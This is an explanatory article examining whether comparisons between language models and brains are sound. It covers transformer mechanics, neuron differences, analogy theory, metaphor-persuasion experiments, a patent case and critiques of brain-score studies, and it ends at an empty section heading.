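# Brain analogies in reasoning about language models

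## What language models are and what a brain analogy claims

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. People often explain how these systems behave by comparing them to the human brain. Some liken a model to a left hemisphere without a right one, to fast intuition without slow deliberation, or to a patient with brain damage whose speech is still fluent but no longer makes sense. Others compare the number of connections in a network with the number of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, in a human brain.

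People who accept such a comparison usually draw a conclusion from it, for example that models will never reason, or that they will match a person once they are big enough. To judge the conclusion, readers need to know something about language models and the brain, and about how much an analogy can prove.

### How a language model produces text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words; "unhelpful" might become "un" and "helpful". The model has a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary, and the vectors for the tokens in the text pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer does some arithmetic on the vectors and adds the result to what was there before, so the vector for "bank" becomes different in a sentence about a river than in one about a loan. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token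 in the vocabulary. A program picks one token based on those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again to get the next one. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of runs.

Most current models use a 2017 layer design called the transformer. Its distinctive step is attention. The model computes three more vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It then scores each token against itself and every earlier token by multiplying the first token's query by the other's key, number by number, and adding up the products. It converts each token's scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a high score between "it" and "trophy" brings information about the trophy into the vector for "it". The rest of the layer is a network of artificial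 neurons that works on each token's vector separately.

The numbers the model multiplies by are called weights, or parameters, and they start out random. In training, a computer runs the model on real text and looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that came next. The error is −log *p*, which is about 0.69 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error, and the program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to reflect whatever helps prediction, including grammar, style and many facts.

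After this training, a network can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. They give it sample conversations to imitate. They also ask people to choose the better of two answers, train a second network to predict those choices, and adjust the model's weights until its answers score well with the second network. For mathematics, programming and other work that a program can check, they have the model make many attempts and adjust its weights to favour whatever led to the successful ones. Developers use this method, called reinforcement learning, to make reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before they answer. Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, and it seems to remember a conversation because the software feeds the earlier text back in.

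### Artificial and biological neurons

An artificial neuron takes in some numbers *x*, multiplies each by a weight *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

One common *f* turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums alone. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 1, the sum is −1 and the output is 0. Raising the first weight to 2 changes the output to 2. The unit is only this calculation, and the computer stores its weights as one row in a table. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that biological neurons are objects one can measure and manipulate, and that researchers mistakenly came to think of artificial neurons the same way when they borrowed the name.

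A biological neuron is a living cell. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes it, the cell catches molecules (neurotransmitters) that other cells release. These molecules can quiet the cell or set off a spike, a sharp burst of electricity that runs down the cell's long tail and makes it release molecules of its own. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them.

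Artificial and real neurons differ in large ways. An artificial neuron outputs a single number with no duration, whereas a real neuron carries information over time in the rate and pattern of its spikes. One neuron in a maggot, for example, has 130 inputs and 200 outputs and fires more the further the maggot's body stretches. Real neurons also vary widely, while the artificial neurons in a given layer all follow the same formula. Some real neurons have axons that run from the base of the spine to the big toe, and some communicate by electrical current instead of molecules. Brains also have neuromodulators, slower chemicals that spread across whole regions and change how circuits behave over seconds to minutes. Mac Shine, a neurobiologist at the University of Sydney, told Quanta Magazine that "you would have no idea where to put that in a neural network".

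An artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron, according to Quanta Magazine. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* cites 2021 work by Beniaguev and colleagues for a figure of up to 1,000 artificial neurons, and adds that this probably explains why nobody has managed to simulate a worm with only 302 neurons. That explanation is a guess, and the figure must depend on how closely one wants to copy the cell.

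### How the brain vocabulary arrived

The vocabulary of neural networks comes from a theory of the brain. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed that each neuron is a logic device, either on or off, and that networks of neurons can calculate with true and false statements. A unit computes "and" if it fires only when both of its inputs are on, and "or" if it fires when at least one is on. Two years later, John von Neumann set out the architecture of the modern digital computer in a 49-page report. Its only citation was to McCulloch and Pitts, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*.

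Neural network research took the idea of learning from psychology. Donald Hebb pointed out in 1949 that pathways in the brain grow stronger with use, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt publicized the perceptron, a machine that adjusted the weights on its connections according to whether its predictions were right. It could read the holes in a punched card and predict whether the next one would fall on the left or the right. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quotes a New York Times report that the US Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

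The historian of science Matthew Cobb, who wrote a history of ideas about the brain, told Quanta Magazine that the McCulloch and Pitts scheme is "complete rubbish", since nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". This seems a fair verdict on the 1943 paper as neuroscience. Even Tomaso Poggio of MIT, who credits the paper with the first description of an artificial neural network, calls artificial neurons caricatures of the real ones. But the objection does not show what networks of such units can compute. In the same article, the neuroscientist Srikanth Ramaswamy says that artificial networks have "no way to reason" as a brain does, and suggests that biological detail would help. Whether he is right has to be settled by testing the machines, because a machine without that detail might reach the same result by other means.

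Engineers kept borrowing from neuroscience for decades. Networks that recognize images follow a simplified version of what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats, where successive layers of cells respond to more and more complex shapes. But backpropagation did not come directly from neuroscience, and the transformer moved the two fields further apart. The Transmitter lists what the transformer's design leaves out. It lacks the recurrent connections of earlier language networks, loops that carried a trace of recent input forward in time, somewhat as brain circuits do. Instead, it marks each token with its position (first, second and so on) and takes in the whole text at once. In place of a working memory, it relies on an input that grows by one token at each step. Even the word "attention" means selecting what to process according to expectation or will to most cognitive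 neuroscientists, but scoring pairs of tokens in a transformer.

### What an analogy asserts

Philosophers call the thing we reason from the "source" and the thing we reason about the "target". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, an analogical argument starts from the premises that the source and target are alike in certain known respects and that the source has some further feature. The conclusion is that the target plausibly has that feature too, or a similar one.

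In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse divided analogies like this into three parts. Her standard example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, compares gas molecules to billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of known similarities, such as having mass. The negative analogy consists of known differences, such as billiard balls having colours when molecules do not. The neutral analogy consists of what a physicist doesn't yet know at the outset, such as whether molecules scatter off one another the way billiard balls do. This untested part makes an analogy useful in research because it gives researchers questions to investigate. The terms go back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921.

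The artificial neuron, treated this way, comes out roughly as follows.

| | Biological neuron (source) | Artificial neuron (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known likeness | Combines many inputs, some exciting and some inhibiting | Sums many inputs, with positive and negative weights |
| Known likeness | Connections change in strength with learning | Weights change in training |
| Known difference | Sends spikes that vary in rate and pattern | Gives out a single number |
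| Known difference | Comes in many types and responds to neuromodulators | Follows one simple formula |
| Untested at the outset | Can one cell stand for one concept? | Can one unit stand for one concept? |

A similarity between artificial neurons and brain cells can become a difference as designs change. According to *More than MACs* (2025), the output of an artificial neuron originally represented a cell's firing rate, which researchers in the 1950s took to be the brain's main code. Later designs kept the name "neuron" but allowed negative outputs, which can't represent firing rates because no cell can fire fewer than zero times a second.

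The idea in the bottom row has a long history in neuroscience, where people argued over "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each respond to one person or thing. Researchers then looked for the equivalent inside artificial networks. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) mentions "cat neurons" in vision networks, "gender neurons" in early language models and, more recently, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a learned pattern in the model's internal activity and need not correspond to any single unit. The analogy gave researchers a good question, which they answered by examining the networks themselves. A single unit sometimes seems to represent a concept, but often the concept is spread across many units.

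Hesse's second idea was that the features within the source must be connected, usually as cause and effect, so counting likenesses is not enough to judge an analogy's strength. If the shared features produce the further feature in the source, there is some reason to expect it in the target. The Navy's hope that the perceptron would reproduce looks weak by this standard, because the adjustable connections it shared with animals are not what makes animals reproduce. The expectation that it would learn was better supported, because changing connections is a large part of how brains learn.

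It is less clear how to weigh similarities against differences. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton found no formula for this in Hesse's work and doubts that a general one exists. He recalls failed analogies that had looked good. For example, physicists supposed that light travels through a medium because sound and water waves do, and no rule of logic would have prevented the mistake. For Norton, an analogy is good when some fact about the two systems supports it, and scientists have to find that fact. Any test of a brain analogy therefore has to end with examining the model itself.

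### Metaphors, models and wishful names

People often describe language models in terms of brains without arguing for the comparison. In *Brains as Computers* (2022), the neuroscientist Romain Brette distinguishes an analogy, which compares two things openly, from a metaphor, which uses the words for one to describe the other without stating the comparison. He is concerned with computer metaphors for the brain. Neuroscientists seldom set out a formal comparison between the two, yet they routinely write of the brain's "algorithms" and "hardware". Brette thinks this feels natural for a bad reason, which is that some of the vocabulary of computing first described people. In the seventeenth century a "computer" was a person who did sums, and "memory" was something that people had. Engineers applied these words to machines, and neuroscientists then applied them back to the brain. Calling a language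 model a brain repeats this borrowing, and some resemblance is bound to appear because the vocabulary for the machine originally described minds.

A scientific model commits its maker to more than an analogy does. (The "model" in "language model" is a statistical model of text and implies nothing about brains.) According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniela Bailer-Jones held that people judge an analogy by how similar the two sides are, and a model by how well it accounts for the data. For example, "The machine is all left brain" is a metaphor. It becomes an analogy when someone says which abilities of the left hemisphere correspond to which abilities of the network, and a model when that correspondence yields a testable prediction.

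One system can accurately predict another's behaviour without working the same way. For example, a computer can solve the Hodgkin–Huxley equations of 1952, which describe the electrical behaviour of a nerve cell, step by step, but Brette points out that the cell does not go through those steps.

Metaphors influence thinking mainly through names, and the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about this in 1976. He wrote that programmers in artificial intelligence label a piece of code UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then half believe that it understands or has goals. He called such labels wishful mnemonics. His remedy, which Mitchell quotes, was to rename the program's main loop G0034 and see whether the programmer could still convince anybody that it implements some part of understanding. McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed, as Paine (2009) notes in a blog post that shares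 the title of McDermott's paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*.

Mitchell applies the complaint to "neural" networks and to machine "learning". She argued partly that the systems of 2021 often could not use what they had learned in a new setting, a claim that needs to be tested again for each later generation. Her point about names does not depend on that claim. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, find the same habit in the terms "hallucination", "chain of thought" and "artificial brain". They report a proposal to call a model's written reasoning "intermediate computations" instead.

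This can be taken too far. McDermott's programmer was guilty only "until proven innocent", so if G0034 does what understanding does, its dull name doesn't count against it. Plain-looking substitutes also carry assumptions. Freire and colleagues discuss the suggestion that a language model resembles a library, and the reply that libraries do not recombine their books into new text. Mitchell argues that brain words mislead the public and can shape how experts think without their noticing, in response to the defence that the words are shorthand experts know not to take literally. Researchers have since tested this claim about readers in experiments.

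## How brain language affects what readers, judges and researchers conclude

In 2008, the psychologist Deena Skolnick Weisberg and four colleagues tested whether mentioning the brain makes an explanation seem better than it is. They gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation, and asked them to rate how satisfying the explanation was from −3 to +3. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones only restated it. The researchers wrote each explanation with and without added neuroscience that was irrelevant to its logic.

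One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. In the neuroscience version, readers also learned that brain scans link the curse to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which locates the curse in the brain but doesn't explain what causes it.

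The team tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones, but adding neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations. It did not raise the experts' ratings of the bad explanations, and they found good explanations less satisfying with neuroscience than without it.

### How well the neuroscience result has held up

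The versions with neuroscience were also longer, and people tend to prefer longer explanations. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) therefore compared versions of matching length, using ratings from 204 undergraduates and 177 online workers. Explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without it 0.11. Length independently made about the same difference. Good explanations averaged 0.58 and bad ones −0.13, so adding irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings about a third as much as replacing a bad explanation with a good one. Individual ratings varied so widely, however, that the neuroscience effect was only about an eighth of a standard deviation.

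In a further experiment in the same paper, 255 people chose between a good and a bad explanation of the same finding. They generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. In another, plain references to the brain swayed the 159 participants as much as technical terms did. Someone writing about AI who avoids jargon but mentions "the brain" may therefore still sway readers.

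Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, ran a larger, preregistered test online. They aimed for 1,000 participants but analysed ratings from 430, ranging from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. The irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Unlike the 2008 team, they did not find that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. Even some of the experienced academics gave high ratings to explanations that explained nothing.

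Their classroom results were different. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation on a scale from −2 to +2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 on its own and 0.28 with the brain sentence added, while the bad one stayed close to zero either way. The online participants with similar education also preferred the good explanation without the brain sentence. The effect therefore depends heavily on the example, so an experiment that tests only one brain sentence about language models could easily mislead.

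Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that pooled 60 experiments and found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild effect on laypeople, averaging about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was 0.28 standard deviations when researchers asked how satisfying or understandable the material was, but only 0.09 when they asked whether it was convincing. This suggests that irrelevant neuroscience makes people feel they understand more while hardly changing their minds.

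The evidence that pictures of brains sway readers is even weaker. McCabe and Castel (2008) reported that images of brain scans made readers rate scientific reasoning more highly, but several teams then failed to reproduce this. In *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* (2013), Farah and Hook reviewed the evidence and found little support for the idea that such images have undue influence.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

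In the neuroscience experiments, the brain words added a false reason, whereas a brain analogy for a language model invites readers to apply what they know about brains to the model. The best-known experiments on this kind of transfer are about crime.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. One version described crime as a wild beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it, but both gave the same statistics. The researchers asked what Addison should do and sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, and social reform, such as better schools. Among students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Most students said the statistics had influenced them, and only 3% mentioned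 the metaphor.

The next experiments tested how this happens. Changing a single word still made a difference: among 253 people, 71% proposed enforcement after reading "Crime is a beast", against 54% after "Crime is a virus". When participants instead supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without either metaphor, the difference disappeared (64% and 65%). Asked which issue they would investigate, 40% of the beast group chose the police or the prisons, against 22% of the virus group. But when the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report, it had no effect on this choice. The paper concludes that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand what they read next. If that is right, an article that opens by calling a language model an artificial brain should mislead more than one that makes the comparison at the end.

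In a 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the same two psychologists reported the effect even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, were not convinced by the original experiments, which had no neutral version and no measure of participants' views beforehand. The Addison report also described the city's "defense systems" as weakened, which could support either metaphor. Steen and colleagues added a version in which crime was just "a problem", and versions without the supporting metaphors. In two of their four experiments, they also asked for people's preferences before the reading. They analysed responses from 253 people in the Netherlands in the first experiment, and from 259, 252 and 1,026 people in the United States in the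 other three.

The researchers found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments, but reading about crime at all did have an effect. They counted how many of a person's two favourite measures were about enforcement. In the first experiment, the average rose from 1.16 before the report to 1.44 after it, whichever version people read. In the largest experiment, the averages were 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the problem version.

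In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that people had come to see one of the five measures on offer differently. In 2011, people rated neighbourhood watch programmes as slightly closer to enforcement than to reform. By 2014 they rated them as closer to reform, but Steen's team had counted them as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also pointed out that only 350 of the 1,026 participants had read the original text with one of the two metaphors. When they combined those 350 with 526 new participants and counted neighbourhood watch as reform, 34.0% of the beast group and 29.6% of the virus group chose enforcement, whereas under the old count the virus group had appeared to favour enforcement more.

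A result is not strong if it changes direction depending on how one answer is classified. A further experiment in the same paper is better evidence, because its 521 participants chose between just two measures, police patrols and school reform. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. On a standard scale where 0.1 counts as small, this difference is 0.09. The effect in the 2011 experiment with the students was about 0.18, although those participants had to think of their own solutions. Party made a much bigger difference than metaphor, with 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats choosing patrols. Metaphor probably has a real effect, but it is only a few percentage points, and some well-run experiments don't detect it.

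### Applying this to AI

None of the participants in these experiments read about a language model, so any conclusion about AI is an extrapolation. A sentence about neurons would probably make a weak explanation of a model more satisfying to people who don't know neuroscience, including most judges and journalists and probably most programmers. It is much less certain whether the sentence would also change how much they trust the model or how dangerous they think it is, because irrelevant neuroscience has little effect on people's agreement.

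Language models add a complication that the crime experiments didn't have, because models talk, and people attribute minds to things that talk. Freire and colleagues discuss the "ELIZA effect", named after a simple chatbot from the 1960s that users credited with understanding and empathy. They suggest that even ordinary grammar may contribute. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker with intentions. Someone who has read that a model is "like a brain" and then trusts it may be responding to the comparison, to words such as "says" and "thinks", or to the fluent answers.

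To separate these, an experimenter would need at least three descriptions of the same model: one with brain words, one with human-like words that do not mention the brain, and one with neither. None of the experiments described above does this. The third description would also be hard to write. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had people rate possible neutral wordings for the crime report and concluded that swapping "beast" for "problem" also changes how vivid and alarming the sentence is. "Statistical text predictor" would have the same flaw, because it avoids brain language but also sounds unimpressive.

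### The Thaler case

Brain language has appeared in at least one court judgment. In *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents*, Australia's commissioner of patents had rejected an application that named an AI system as the inventor. According to an article in The Conversation by a researcher who studies how legal academics discuss AI, the Federal Court judge who first heard the case allowed the application on two grounds. The first was that "inventor" describes a function that a person or a thing could perform, much as "dishwasher" can mean either an employee or a kitchen appliance. The second was that the system could count as autonomous, a conclusion the judge reached by analogy with human neurons.

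The second step is a weak analogy in Hesse's sense, because the shared feature, a network of connected units, is not enough to produce autonomy. Such a network may well be necessary for human autonomy, but a worm has one too and would not be named as an inventor on a patent application. Showing that the system was autonomous would require examining what it did without instructions and what its operators did for it.

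The Full Federal Court later overturned the decision because Australian patent law requires a human inventor. This ruled out the "dishwasher" argument and made the comparison with neurons irrelevant, so the reversal was not a ruling on whether neural networks resemble brains. No one can tell whether the original judge would have decided differently without the analogy, because he had another argument and people often use a metaphor to explain a view they already hold.

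Lawyers commonly explained the technology as the judge did. The same researcher reviewed every use of "neural network" in a set of Australian law journals from 2015 to 2021 and found nearly 50 papers that used the term. Only three attempted any mathematics beyond a general reference to statistics, and none used a formula or computer code. Two-thirds of the explanations referred to the mind or to biological neurons, and most of those suggested that AI systems actually replicate what human minds or brains do. The comparison is therefore widespread among these legal academics, but finding out whether it changed their conclusions would require comparing them with similar lawyers who had learned about neural networks some other way.

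### Concluding that people are language models

People also use language models as an analogy for the human mind. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) uses the title term for the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model. The reasoning is that if these models can talk like people, perhaps people think like them. He argues that this does not follow, because different processes can produce similar language. He accepts limited comparisons, since people do predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, but considers it a bias to treat these similarities as a general account of the human mind.

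Capraro proposes two ways the belief could spread. People may notice that they and language models produce similar language, and assume that they are alike in other ways too. Or they may start to describe their own memory and conversation in terms like "training data" and "next-token prediction" because they hear those terms every day. Psychologists did the same with earlier machines, adopting the language of hydraulics and then of computing.

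He lists some harms that might result. Employers who think of staff as producers of text may find it natural to replace them. Teachers may accept a fluent answer as proof of understanding. Doctors may focus too much on what patients say and too little on how they look, a serious mistake when a patient speaks well but is visibly getting worse. And if an action is only the output of earlier inputs, it may seem pointless to ask people for their reasons or hold them responsible.

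All of this is hypothesis, as Capraro says. He reports no data and notes that there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has. He also thinks some people will resist it, including nurses, therapists and others whose work regularly exposes them to parts of human life that have little to do with producing text. A survey could at least test that prediction, but because he defines the belief as a bias, it would have to distinguish people who exaggerate a superficial likeness from people who have weighed the evidence and think the resemblance is deep.

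### Whether to give up the words

Some researchers want their colleagues to use far fewer brain terms. Bavaresco, in *Are Recent Generative AI Models 'Thinking' Thanks to 'Brain-Inspired' Design Choices?* (2026), argues that "brain-inspired" is too vague to be informative. The hippocampus is involved in memory and area V1 in the early stages of vision, so a design based on one has little to do with a design based on the other. Even naming the area leaves the term vague, because neuroscientists describe the same area in terms of single cells, whole populations of cells, connections to other regions, or what goes wrong when it is damaged.

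She also thinks the label leads researchers to credit the wrong cause. Getting a network to work takes a great deal of debugging and adjustment, so it is often hard to tell whether the idea from neuroscience helped or one of the adjustments did. An engineer can partly address this by training the same network with and without the brain-inspired component and giving both versions equal care. Journals also mostly publish the brain-inspired designs that succeeded, and correcting this requires people to publish the many that failed.

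The case for keeping brain words is mainly practical. Specialists already use "neural network" and "attention" as shorthand with exact technical meanings, and new names would make decades of papers harder for students to follow. New names would also be clumsy. Bavaresco's literal substitute for "thinking" is "think-token-augmented next-word prediction", and she admits that such expressions are painful to read. Brain words have also led researchers to useful experiments, such as the search for single units that stand for concepts. If the effect on readers is as small as the better experiments suggest, banning the vocabulary would give up these benefits for a modest gain.

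This defence works better for specialists talking to each other than for a judge or a newspaper reader, who doesn't know the technical meaning. Freire and colleagues favour describing AI systems by the specific capacities they have demonstrated, which doesn't require new names for everything. A writer can keep "neural network" and immediately explain that it is a large calculation with adjustable numbers. In a patent case, a witness could tell the court which steps the machine carried out and which a person did, without mentioning neurons.

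## Whether predicting brain activity shows that a model works like a brain

Neuroscientists have tried to measure directly how similar language models are to brains. They record people's brain activity as they read or hear a text, run the same text through a model, and check how well the numbers inside the model predict the recordings. The result is the model's "brain score". People who think the similarity is more than shared terminology usually cite high brain scores as evidence.

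### How researchers compute the score

Most recordings come from one of three methods. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels and takes a new picture about every two seconds. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head many times a second. Electrocorticography uses electrodes on the surface of the brain, so researchers rely on patients who already have them for medical reasons, usually epilepsy.

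The recordings go into a table *Y*, with a row for each word or sentence and a column for each voxel, sensor or electrode. The researchers run the same text through the model and copy the vectors from one of its layers into a second table, *X*, with the same rows. They set some rows aside as a test. Using the other rows, they look for a table of weights, *W*, that converts the model's numbers into the brain's, so that the predicted response of each voxel is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. Then they apply the weights to the test rows and correlate the predictions with the recordings. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, did it this way:

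*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*Y*, using the training rows

*R* = corr(*Y*, *XW*), using the test rows

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and *λ* sets a penalty on large weights to reduce overfitting to noise. *R* is the brain score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for useless ones. Researchers repeat the procedure with different test rows and average the results. They often do this for every layer and report the best layer's score.

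Brain recordings are so noisy that no model could score near 1. Researchers therefore estimate a "noise ceiling", for example by predicting one person's recordings from other people's, and often divide the model's score by it. In Caucheteux and King's fMRI data, a middle layer of one model scored 0.048 and the ceiling was 0.060, a ratio of 0.8. But a correlation of 0.048 accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation in the recordings, partly because the score is averaged over the whole brain, including areas that hardly respond to language. The ceiling is also only an estimate. In the MEG data, the same layer scored 0.041, twice the ceiling of 0.020, so a model that reaches 100% of a ceiling has not necessarily captured everything the brain does.

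### The argument that brains and models both predict

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) tested how well 43 models predicted brain activity in three existing datasets. Ten people had read short passages in an fMRI scanner, five had read 52 separate sentences with electrodes on their brains, and five had listened to eight stories in a scanner. GPT2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, did best and reached 100% of the noise ceiling in one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain". Even untrained transformers, with random weights, did surprisingly well, so they suggested that the transformer's design might itself be brain-like.

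In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Goldstein, Zada and colleagues looked for prediction in the brain more directly. They had 50 people go through the transcript of a 30-minute podcast and guess each of its 5,113 words from the ten words before it. People guessed 28% of the words correctly, and the words they predicted well were mostly the ones GPT-2 predicted well (*r* = 0.79). Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on their brains then listened to the podcast. A word's vector predicted their brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before they heard the word. This could happen even if the brain wasn't predicting anything, because neighbouring words tend to have related vectors. The result held when the researchers removed the information in the previous word's vector, though words further back might still have carried information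 about the upcoming word.

Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains and models share three principles: they predict the next word, they register surprise when the prediction is wrong, and they represent words according to context. They also wrote that the internal mechanisms differ, a qualification that people citing the paper can easily leave out.

Caucheteux and King used another team's published brain recordings of 102 people reading Dutch sentences. They trained 36 transformer designs on the same text, so differences in training data could not explain differences in scores. They compared the networks at about 100 stages of training. Networks that predicted words more accurately had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.57 for fMRI and 0.77 for MEG. But the best word predictors scored lower than slightly worse ones, and the middle layers scored higher than the last layers,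 which are closest to the prediction.

The argument from these studies is that the brain works by predicting words, because models that predict words better also match the brain better. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, proposed another explanation. To predict the next word, a network has to discover many features of language, such as the topic of a passage or the grammatical role of a word. A brain that never predicted anything would still need those features to understand a sentence. If so, better predictors would match the brain better whether or not the brain predicts words. This would also explain the high scores in the middle layers, where a network may hold general features before it narrows them down to a guess about one word. The activity that Goldstein's team found before word onset is better evidence of prediction in the brain than any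 correlation across models, though it reveals little about how the brain predicts.

### How shuffling leaks the answer

Some of the scores were also inflated. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed Schrimpf's three datasets, and the same team published a larger reanalysis, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). One member of the team, Idan Blank, had also co-written the original study. The main problem was that Schrimpf's team had picked the test rows at random (a "shuffled split"), so sentences from one passage could end up in both the training rows and the test rows.

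This matters because brain scans taken close together resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. Suppose a voxel's responses to three sentences about bees are 7, 8 and 9, because its signal is drifting upwards, and its responses to three sentences about volcanoes are 2, 3 and 4. A shuffled split might put the first and third bee sentences in the training rows and the second in the test. Someone who knew only that the test sentence came between those two could guess 8, halfway between 7 and 9, and be right. With a "contiguous" split, the whole bee passage goes into the test, so only the volcano responses are left to learn from, and knowing which sentences were neighbours doesn't help.

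A language model can benefit from this leak without matching the brain in any interesting way. Its input for each sentence includes the earlier sentences of the passage, so neighbouring sentences tend to get similar vectors.

To find out how much the leak mattered, the team built a baseline that contained no language. It gave each passage its own code and neighbouring sentences similar codes. With shuffled splits, GPT2-XL did not predict brain activity significantly better than this baseline on any of the three datasets. The baseline accounted for over 80% of what GPT2-XL explained in the passage data, over half in the sentence data and nearly all in the story data. With contiguous splits, the baseline necessarily scored zero, while GPT2-XL's scores fell but stayed above zero.

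Switching from shuffled to contiguous splits also changed which layers looked most brain-like in the passage data, from the early and late layers to the middle ones. Among models that take context into account, the link between how well a model predicted words and its brain score was no longer significant in any of the three datasets. That link had been the main support for the claim about predictive processing.

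Hadidi and colleagues found that the way researchers represent a sentence could also decide a result. The fMRI data had one response per sentence, but a model has a vector for every token, so researchers must either take the last token's vector or combine them all. Models that process text only from left to right significantly beat models that use context on both sides in 51.1% of comparisons on the passage data when the last token's vector was used, but in less than 10% when the vectors were averaged or summed.

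### Position and word rate

The corrected scores did not show what information the models were capturing. The team built a second baseline from the position of each word or sentence and, for the two fMRI datasets, the number of words in each sentence or scan. In every dataset, this baseline accounted for over 98% of what an untrained GPT2-XL explained.

Even a network with random weights contains information about a sentence's position and length. Feghhi and colleagues explain that GPT2-XL adds a fixed vector for each position to its input, so sentences in the same place in a passage have similar representations even before training. Sentence length has an effect when researchers add up the token vectors, because the network's arithmetic tends to make their values slightly positive on average, which gives longer sentences larger sums. An untrained model's score on these datasets is therefore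 not evidence that the transformer is built like a brain.

For trained models, the team calculated how much of the score simple features could account for:

share = 1 − (*R*²(both) − *R*²(simple)) / *R*²(model)

*R*² is the proportion of variation in the test data that the predictions explain. If a model explains 4%, the simple features explain 3.5% and both together explain 4.5%, the model adds one percentage point to the simple features. That point is a quarter of the model's 4%, so the simple features account for the other 75% of its score. On the passage data, the simple features were position, word count and a fixed vector for each word that ignores context, and they accounted for over 85% of GPT2-XL's score. In the other two datasets, position and word rate alone accounted for over 80% of the score in one and nearly 100% in the other. Adding GPT2-XL to the simple features significantly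 improved the predictions in only 3.4% of voxels and 4.7% of electrodes, and in none of the 60 brain regions in the story data. Three other models, including one from Meta's Llama 3.2 family, gave similar results.

Position may be more than a trivial feature, however. In the sentence data, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, and the researchers who first reported this linked it to meaning building up over the sentence. A position counter would predict the rise as well as a model of meaning would, and Hadidi and colleagues accept that these data cannot distinguish the two. They also note that small, noisy datasets put large models at a disadvantage, because a model with thousands of numbers per sentence can easily fit the noise.

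### What the defenders say

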